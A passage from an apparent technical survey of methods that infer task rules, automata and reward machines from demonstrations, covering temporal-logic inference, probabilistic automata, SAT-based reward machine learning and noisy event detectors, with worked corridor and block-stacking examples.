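The ordered rule is about 13 times as probable as "visit both rooms", even though one demonstration violates that order. The learner doesn't need labelled failures, because random behaviour shows how likely an agent is to satisfy the rule by accident.

Computing q is the slow part, so the search avoids it where possible. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the narrower rule has the smaller q and scores at least as well. The algorithm orders the candidates by implication and starts from the narrowest. It computes q for a rule only when more demonstrations satisfy it than satisfy any of the rules just below it in that order.

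In the test, a robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava. Five demonstrations had to teach it one more requirement, to dry off after touching water before it recharged. The algorithm chose among 930 candidates, computed q for 172 of them, and after about 95 seconds returned

H( (yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown) )

This is a formula of temporal logic, and it reads as follows:

- "Yellow", "blue" and "brown" mean that the agent is on a charging, water or drying tile.
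- H means "at every step so far".
- ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if … then".
- P blue means that the agent has been on water at least once.
- ¬blue S brown means that the agent has not been on water since it was last on a drying tile.

In words, whenever the agent recharges, if it has ever been wet, it has stayed out of the water since it last dried off. In the same notation, the corridor's ordered task is P(office ∧ P coffee).

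The drawback of preferring narrow rules is that the narrowest rule that fits, "do exactly what the demonstrator did", would win if it were among the candidates. The researchers excluded it by generating candidates from a small grammar of short formulas, which also happened to contain the right rule. The choice of grammar therefore largely took the place of a prior.

### Allowing for bad luck

The 2017 formula treats good luck as something the agent can choose, as we saw in the stairs example. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replaced it with one based on causal entropy. In their model, the agent receives a reward θ at the end of the episode if it has satisfied the rule, and nothing otherwise. A binary search finds the θ at which the agent succeeds as often as the demonstrators did. The soft Bellman equations then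 give the probability of each action.

Since success depends on the whole history, these equations need a value for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. A binary decision diagram represents these histories compactly. It starts from a tree of yes-or-no decisions, some made by the agent and some by chance, then merges identical branches and skips decisions that make no difference. In the three-move corridor, an agent that turns right at the start can no longer deliver a coffee, so the diagram skips the agent's remaining choice. Each skipped choice among k actions adds log k to the value, which is the entropy of choosing uniformly at random. The diagram grows at most linearly with the length of the episode.

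They tested this on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent slipped on one move in 32. The task combined recharging within ten steps, avoiding lava and drying off. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping, and the learner wasn't told which. These are the log-likelihoods of the demonstrations under each rule, relative to random behaviour:

| Rule | Relative log-likelihood |
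|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

The demonstrations were about 160,000 times as likely under the true rule as under the runner-up. Its diagram had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

The causal model can infer a task from a single failure. In one example, wind blew an agent off course, and the agent never reached the charging tile. The causal model made this trajectory more than three times as likely under "recharge and avoid lava" as under either half of the rule alone. The older model ranked the true rule last. In both tests, however, the researchers supplied the handful of rules to compare. They said good priors are essential to avoid overfitting, but left open how to set them and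 how to find candidate rules.

### Asking which step looks strange

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, addressed the search for candidates with a method called DISS, which looks for steps that the current rule makes unlikely. It represents rules as automata and repeats three steps:

1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with the labelled examples collected so far. At first there are none.
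2. Compute how an agent with this task would probably act, and find a point where the demonstrator did something surprising.
3. Sample a trajectory that leaves the demonstration at this point, and reverse its label. If the current rule counts the trajectory as a success and so makes the demonstrator's choice look foolish, label it a failure.

Suppose the demonstration is HCHO and the current rule is "visit the Office". An agent following this rule would turn left first, as the demonstration does, only about one time in three, because turning right reaches the Office at once. The algorithm might therefore label HOHO a failure. "Visit Coffee" is a simple rule that fits this label, but it makes the agent equally likely to turn either way at the end, so the algorithm labels HCHC a failure too. "Visit both rooms" fits both labels, but it makes the agent equally likely to turn either way at the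 start. Once the algorithm also labels HOHC a failure, the only remaining rule is "visit Coffee, then the Office", which makes both demonstrated turns nearly certain.

The labels are guesses and can be wrong, so DISS uses simulated annealing and regularly returns to one of the best automata it has found. It scores an automaton by its length in bits plus the total surprise of the demonstrations.

On the same recharging task, DISS received one unfinished demonstration and the information that the agent must recharge and avoid lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In a second test, it received two complete demonstrations without that information, and it made its largest improvement at round 15, when it inferred that touching lava means permanent failure. In both tests it found more probable automata, and found them sooner, than listing automata by size or choosing the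 point of departure at random. The researchers simplified the problem by removing plain tiles from the sequences and treating a run of one colour as a single event. The learned automata still differed from the true one where this grid gave no evidence.

### Recording the preferred order

A plain automaton doesn't distinguish between permitted orders of steps, although a demonstrator may prefer one. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, capture this preference by giving each transition a probability. Their method clusters positions that recur across demonstrations and treats each cluster as a subgoal. Each node represents the set of subgoals completed so far, and a transition's probability is the share of demonstrations that took it from that node.

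From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, the method learned an automaton that allows six orders of placing the blocks. A robot arm then followed the most probable transition at each node. When the yellow block was missing, the robot switched to another permitted order instead of waiting. The method needs only one pass through the demonstrations, whereas a general method for finding automata ran out of time on tasks with more than three subgoals.

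The speed comes from strong assumptions. Each subgoal can occur only once, so the automaton can't describe repeated deliveries. Following the most likely transition at each node also may not produce the most common order. If 60 per cent of demonstrators start with red and then split evenly between two orders, while the other 40 per cent follow one order that starts with yellow, the robot starts with red and follows an order that only 30 per cent chose. Demonstrators may also start with red only because it is closer.

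*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) transferred a similar automaton to a changed map. An underwater robot had to avoid coral and visit a school of fish and a shipwreck in either order, preferably the shipwreck first. From 1,000 sequences, the learner recovered the automaton's exact structure, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true values. When the researchers moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the robot visited the fish first, which the automaton permits. But the researchers had generated the sequences from the true automaton, so this was an easier test than learning from people.

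### Asking for comparisons

The learner in ATIG-DIRL queries whether particular sequences complete the task. In *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, Ameesh Shah (2026) notes that people are relatively bad at giving such yes-or-no labels and find it easier to say which of two trajectories they prefer. His method uses both kinds of question. It assumes that nobody prefers a failure to a success, so if someone prefers HCHO to HOHO, the learner can discard any rule that accepts HOHO and rejects HCHO. At each step, the learner compares one question of each kind and chooses between them based on their cost and how many candidate rules each is expected to eliminate.

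When yes-or-no questions carried eight times the penalty of comparisons, the average number of yes-or-no questions for one standard test automaton fell from 11.4 to 4.2, with 9.1 comparisons added. For another, the average fell only from 18.7 to 12.2, with 78.7 comparisons added. Both numbers rise quickly with the size of the automaton. In one family of tasks, going from three nodes to six raised the comparisons from 34 to 219 and the yes-or-no questions from 5 to 24. Programs gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show whether people would find the extra comparisons worthwhile.

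### Formulas from imperfect records

Someone who knows the rule can also state it directly. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) reports growing interest in using language models to translate ordinary sentences into formulas. Learning a formula from examples remains difficult, particularly when they contain errors.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for faulty sensors. They consider every sequence within a fixed number of changes of the recorded one, and try to find a short formula that fits at least one sequence from each such group. In one test, the true rule for an air conditioner was

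G( (hot ∧ occupied) → X on )

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". If the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioner must be on one step later. In three of four tests, the method returned G(on → occupied), which says that the air conditioner runs only when someone is there. This formula reverses the implication and omits both the temperature and the delay. A system that never switched on would satisfy it. The learner had examples of forbidden behaviour as well as correct behaviour, and had been told that the formula must mention occupancy and the air conditioner.

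### When success comes in degrees

A rule can't express how much extra time a driver would accept for a smoother road. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no task can sometimes produce the same behaviour as a graded one. For example, if a runner might lose the race at any moment, the rule "win the race" is enough to make them run as fast as possible. But this works only when the environment contains the right risk, and no similar risk determines how much extra time a smoother road is worth.

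Another approach measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a rule. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) uses a standard measure called robustness, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula. For "always stay more than 20 cm from the red area", robustness is the trajectory's smallest distance from the red area minus 20 cm. This gives a learner more guidance than a single yes or no at the end, but the demonstrator doesn't necessarily care about a wider margin.

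*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) keeps a numerical reward for the task and learns only the rule that constrains it. The method alternates between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best formulas found so far, searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and the learner's earlier attempts violate. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximise reward while obeying that formula. The learner produces its own negative examples, but it has to practise the task to get them.

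In one simulated task, the agent had to avoid red areas throughout and blue areas until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method learned nearly the right formula, with a distance of 0.267 from blue instead of 0.25, and trajectories that obeyed it broke the true rule only 1.3 per cent of the time. When the task was to visit red, green and blue in that order, trajectories that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule 18.5 per cent of the time. In new environments, the method broke the true rules less often than any of the five methods it was compared with, nearly all of which broke them in more than 85 per cent of episodes. But when the task was to insert a peg into holes tilted at new angles, it still broke the true rule in 63.3 per cent of episodes. Most of these violations were slight, but under a yes-or-no rule they count the same as complete failures.

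## How much behaviour does it take to identify the task structure?

Most methods for learning an automaton or a rule return the best fit they can find, with no guarantee that it is the right one. L∗ has that guarantee, but it needs a teacher who knows which sequences complete the task. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) examines how much of an expert's behaviour a learner needs if it never sees the rewards, the machine's nodes or which sequences succeed.

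Their learner knows the labelling function. The expert chooses its actions based on the state and the current node, but the learner can't see the node. Instead, it knows the probability that the expert takes each action, for every state and every sequence of labels that can lead to that state.

### Same place, different choices

Suppose the agent in the corridor delivers coffees endlessly. Each cell has its own label, so we can write label histories as walks. The agent usually turns left after H and right after HCH. It is in the Hall both times, so only a difference in node can account for this. The two histories must therefore lead to different nodes.

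The same argument works for any two histories that end in the same state but lead to different action probabilities. It doesn't work in reverse, because two different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

The learner turns each such pair of histories into a constraint for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. There is one variable for each possible transition, which is true if label l takes the machine from node i to node j. The conditions are:

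- Each label leads from each node to exactly one node.
- The two histories in each pair end in different nodes.
- If a label moves the machine into a node, repeating that label keeps it there. This condition is optional, and suits tasks where it doesn't matter how long the agent spends on each step.

The learner starts with one node and adds more until the solver finds a solution, so it returns the smallest machine that fits. In the corridor, one node isn't enough because H and HCH need different ones. With two nodes and three labels, there are 64 possible machines:

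| Longest history known | Machines that fit | Machines that also satisfy the repetition condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 64 | 27 |
| 3 cells | 8 | 2 |
| 5 cells | 2 | 1 |

The two machines left in the last column after three cells differ in what happens when an agent with a coffee reaches the Office. In one, the agent no longer has the coffee, and in the other it keeps the coffee permanently. SMIRL could not choose between them using HCHO either. Histories of five cells include HCHOH, after which the agent turns left again, so the delivery must have changed the node.

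Without the repetition condition, even arbitrarily long histories cannot rule out one incorrect machine, which switches nodes every time the agent enters the Hall. In this corridor, it separates visits with coffee from visits without coffee as well as the true machine does, because the agent never spends two moves in a row in the Hall.

Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies make the same choices after every possible label history. No amount of behaviour from that environment can distinguish them. For machines with one node, this is the familiar ambiguity of ordinary rewards. But two machines can be equivalent in one environment and not in another. If the agent were allowed to wait in the Hall, the odd machine would switch nodes during the wait and stop tracking the coffee correctly.

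Once the learner has the nodes and transitions, it forms the product MDP and uses ordinary IRL to fit a reward for each node-label pair. Only this second stage uses the transition probabilities and assumes that the expert acts optimally, apart from deliberate randomness. The first stage would also work with a bad expert, as long as the expert's choices depended only on the state and the node.

### How long do the histories have to be?

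Let |S| be the number of states in the environment and u_max an upper limit on the number of nodes in the true machine. Shehab and colleagues proved that the learner recovers a policy-equivalent machine if it knows the expert's action probabilities after all histories of up to

|S| × u_max²

labels. For the corridor, this is 3 × 2² = 12. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the learned machine satisfies every constraint from histories up to this length, but a longer pair shows that it is wrong. The machine puts both histories in the same node, although the expert chooses differently after them in the same state.
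2. Follow one of these histories with the true machine and the learned machine running side by side. At each step, write down the state, the true node and the learned node. There are at most |S| × u_max × u_max such combinations.
3. If the history is longer than that, some combination must occur twice. Cut out the steps between the two occurrences. The remaining history is still possible and ends in the same combination.
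4. Keep cutting until both histories are within the limit. The expert still chooses differently after them, and the learned machine still puts them in the same node. But then a short pair already violates one of the constraints, which contradicts step 1.

The researchers tested this on a patrol task. The agent moves around a grid of 16 cells, divided into rooms A, B, C and D, and must visit the rooms in that order. The true machine has four nodes, for which the theorem gives a sufficient history length of 256 labels, but six labels were enough. The solver found six machines, all identical to the true one except for the names of their nodes.

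In a second version, a hallway separated the rooms and there were only nine cells. The theorem's limit fell to 144, but the learner now needed histories of nine labels because the agent had to pass through the hallway between rooms. The theorem guarantees that some finite length is enough, but its limit is a poor estimate of the length needed.

### When success looks like failure

Another test used three coloured blocks on three piles, with 60 possible arrangements. The robot had to produce one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden one in between. If it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it received 0.2 once and then nothing.

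After the robot finishes or fails the task, the reward no longer depends on what it does, so it moves blocks at random. A learner that sees only actions can't distinguish the two outcomes. With histories of up to eight labels, the smallest machine that fitted had three nodes, one fewer than the true machine. When the researchers allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted.

The smaller machine can still lead to the right behaviour. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, so a single reward of about 100 for succeeding has the same effect. The smaller machine is therefore enough to get the robot to stack the blocks correctly, but it has no separate node to show when the task has failed.

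### From probabilities to recordings

Nobody has a table of an expert's action probabilities after every history. Shehab and colleagues therefore also estimate them from demonstrations, by counting how often the expert took each action. The estimates for two histories will nearly always differ a little by chance, so the learner needs a test for real differences. If the expert visited a state n times after a given history and has |A| actions to choose from, the probability that the estimates are off by more than ε in total is at most

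(2^|A| − 2) × exp(−nε²/2)

The learner sets ε to half the observed difference between the two histories. It accepts the difference as real if the two error probabilities add up to no more than a chosen threshold.

Suppose the agent in the corridor turns left 80 per cent of the time without a coffee and right 80 per cent of the time with one. If the observed frequencies match these figures and the threshold is 5 per cent, the learner needs 25 visits to the Hall after each history. If the preference were only 55 per cent in each case, the learner would need 877. Longer tasks also leave less data for each history, because the number of possible histories doubles with each trip from the Hall.

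This table gives the number of machines that still fitted after different numbers of simulated block-stacking demonstrations, each 20 steps long. The first task was to produce three arrangements in order, and the second was the one with the forbidden arrangement. Both columns count each machine twice because its nodes can swap names:

| Demonstrations | Three arrangements in order | Forbidden arrangement |
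|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

Identifying the first machine took a million demonstrations. In the second task, a million demonstrations still left two candidate machines. In one of them, passing through the forbidden arrangement after the first stage has no consequences. Demonstrations that would rule out this candidate are rare, because the robot must pass through the forbidden arrangement and then, while moving at random, return to a state where the comparison is informative.

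Some differences that pass the test are still false alarms, and a single false constraint can leave the solver with no solution. The researchers therefore also used a tolerant version of the solver, which satisfies as many of these constraints as possible. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to touch blue, yellow and red targets in that order. From a million demonstrations, the strict solver found no machine and the tolerant one found two. The tolerant solver returned the same two when the researchers removed the false alarms by hand, so the remaining ambiguity came from missing evidence, not from the false alarms.

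They also used 200 recordings, each 22 steps long, of real water-deprived mice exploring a maze in the dark. When limited to machines with at most two nodes, the learner found a single machine, in which the mouse first heads for the water and then changes its behaviour. This agrees with earlier studies of the same animals, which found that they drink and then explore or go home.

The learner found a plausible point at which the mice changed their behaviour, but the fitted reward explained little of what they did before or after it. The distance between the mice's estimated policy and the policy the reward implied was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a policy that chooses at random. Adding a third node didn't help.

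### Learning the labels as well

In a 2026 follow-up, Shehab and colleagues removed the labelling function, so the solver also has to decide which label each state gets. It starts from histories of states. If the expert chooses differently after two histories, the labels and transitions together must take those histories to different nodes. The researchers proved that histories of up to |S| × u_max² states are again enough.

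The difficulty is the number of histories. The 16-cell patrol task had 382,000 histories of up to nine states, which produced 414 million constraints. The researchers gave the solver only a random sample of these. It recovered the patrol machine and correctly grouped the cells into rooms.

To avoid listing every history, the learner can choose which ones to ask about:

1. Use short histories to narrow down the candidates, and take a sample of the machines that still fit.
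2. Look for two slightly longer histories that end in the same state, where about half of the sampled machines put them in the same node and half do not.
3. Ask how the expert would act after each history. If the answers differ, discard every machine that puts them in the same node.
4. Repeat with longer histories until the remaining machines differ only in the names of their nodes and labels.

In the corridor, two machines still fit the expert's behaviour after histories of three cells. HCH and HCHOH would be a good pair to ask the expert about, because the machine in which the agent keeps the coffee for good puts them in the same node and the true machine doesn't. The expert turns right after HCH and left after HCHOH, so they can't share a node, and the learner can discard the first machine. If the expert had turned the same way after both, the learner could not have discarded either machine,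 since different nodes can lead to the same choices.

On the patrol task, this saved a lot of memory and about half the time:

| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Constraints | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for constraints | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The first step, which still used every history of up to six states, took about two-thirds of the time in the second column. When the learner compared 200 machines at a time, it found the right answer in nearly all 30 trials. Choosing the pairs at random left 378 candidates on average.

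A second task was to carry goods around a danger zone from a pickup point to a drop-off point. Histories of up to three states left more than 150,000 candidate machines. Comparing 100 machines at a time, the learner found the right one in all 15 trials using histories of up to 12 states. Random choice had made no progress by the time histories reached 20 states.

Unlike L∗, this method doesn't require anyone to say whether a sequence completes the task, but it does require the expert's exact action probabilities after histories that the learner picks, some of which the expert might never produce. A person could supply these probabilities only by acting many times in each situation. There must also be few states and actions, and fitting the reward afterwards requires a model of the environment. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation for a practical method, and suggest combining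 it with their earlier statistical test for recorded demonstrations.

The solver would also have to learn the labels again for each new map, because it labels each of the 16 cells separately. It can discover that four cells form a room, but not what makes them a room. A hand-written labelling function based on what a place looks like, such as "there is a coffee machine here", carries over to new maps.

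### Labels from camera images

Labels based on appearance could come from a camera. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* uses a pretrained neural network to convert video frames into lists of numbers, then builds a reward machine from clusters of similar frames. The method assumes that demonstrators spend more time at subgoals than anywhere else, so subgoals appear as dense clusters. The clustering algorithm determines how many there are.

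The frame closest to the centre of each cluster becomes that cluster's reference picture, and the cluster's label holds when the current image is close enough to the picture. People can look at these pictures to check which subgoals the robot has inferred. The method adds a transition to the machine for every step from one cluster to another in the demonstrations.

The tests used a simulated robot arm and human demonstrations of five tasks with two or three blocks. The inferred machines captured the structure of the tasks well enough for the robot to learn them. One demonstration was enough for stacking three blocks in a fixed order, but placing three blocks in any order required six, one for each order.

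The method needs no hand-written events, but it gives each cluster of pictures a single node, which limits how much history the machine can store. Suppose a camera above the corridor shows only where the agent is, and the Hall, Coffee and Office each form a cluster. From HCHO, the method would learn transitions from the Hall to Coffee, from Coffee to the Hall and from the Hall to the Office. The Hall has the same node before and after the coffee, so an agent that walks straight to the Office reaches the final node without getting coffee.

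This problem doesn't arise with blocks on a table, because the image shows which blocks are already in place. A reward on single images could describe these tasks, and the machine mainly serves to reward the robot for intermediate steps. The method gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and adds potential-based shaping, with a higher potential for nodes closer to the goal. It doesn't infer the size of the reward from the demonstrations.

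### Detectors that make mistakes

Even with the right list of events, real detectors are unreliable. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 cells and two coffee machines. A detector gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the cell has a coffee machine, but when it reports one, it is right only 65 per cent of the time. Most cells have no coffee machine, so rare mistakes produce about one false alarm for every two correct reports.

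Prob-IRM learns the structure of a reward machine by practising the task itself instead of watching an expert. At the end of each episode, the agent learns for certain whether it reached the goal, hit a dead end or did neither, and the rewards for these outcomes are fixed in advance at 1, −1 and 0. Because it observes the outcomes directly, Prob-IRM doesn't do inverse reinforcement learning.

Prob-IRM keeps a probability for every node instead of assuming that it knows the current one. To learn the machine, it does the following:

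1. For each recorded episode, draw ten versions of what might really have happened, using the detectors' probabilities.
2. Give more weight to versions that come up often.
3. Search for a machine that balances simplicity against the weight of the examples it gets wrong.
4. Keep practising with this machine, and look for a new one if the probabilities of its nodes too often disagree with how episodes turn out.

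In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first required events were unreliable, with a confidence as low as 80 per cent. Prob-IRM learned to deliver coffee, or coffee and mail, about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written machine, though it took longer. A method that assumes its detectors are correct worked well on these tasks with perfect detectors but much worse with unreliable ones. A recurrent network never solved the tasks reliably.

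When the agent had to visit a series of places in order with 80 per cent confidence in its detectors, Prob-IRM did well with up to three places, worse with four and very badly with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the probability of recording a successful episode without errors falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each event has an 80 per cent chance of being recorded correctly, the chance of recording every event correctly is 51 per cent for three events and 33 per cent for five, before counting false alarms elsewhere.

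When several detectors in the coffee task were unreliable, the agent performed better with the learned machine than with the correct one. With the correct machine, small probabilities of having fetched and delivered a coffee built up over time until the agent wrongly concluded that it had finished. The learned machine's structure slowed this buildup. A machine that works well with faulty detectors may therefore not describe the task accurately.

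A learner can also infer the wrong task structure from demonstrations without noise. Suppose the only way to the Office leads through the coffee room. Every agent that reaches the Office has then visited Coffee first, so a learner that prefers small machines will leave out the coffee step. The smaller machine gives the same rewards as the true one in that building, but it would reward an agent that arrives without coffee in a building with another way into the Office. As with policy-equivalent machines, more episodes from the first building wouldn't help.

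### What pretrained models can and cannot settle

Large pretrained models could supply the labels, since a model that recognises a coffee machine in one building will probably recognise one in another. Shehab and colleagues suggest using them to extend their method from small grids to camera images. Vision-language models already divide videos of a task into named steps.

Parac and colleagues give some idea of how imperfect learned detectors would affect the rest of the system. They trained simple classifiers on data from 1,000 random episodes and used them in place of the simulated detectors. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 means no missed events and no false alarms. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than an agent given the correct machine, but both fell well short of the best possible performance, so knowing the task structure didn't make up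 for poor labels.

Comparing histories is a way to check labels or automata from any source. Suppose a model outputs "office" as the only event in a corridor where the agent can also wait. The walks HHH and HCH then have identical labels, but a delivering agent turns left after the first and right after the second, so the list must be missing an event. Similarly, a proposed automaton is wrong if it puts two histories in the same node and the expert acts differently after them.

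This check can't detect an unnecessary step that every demonstrator happens to take, like the one past D in SMIRL's office automaton.
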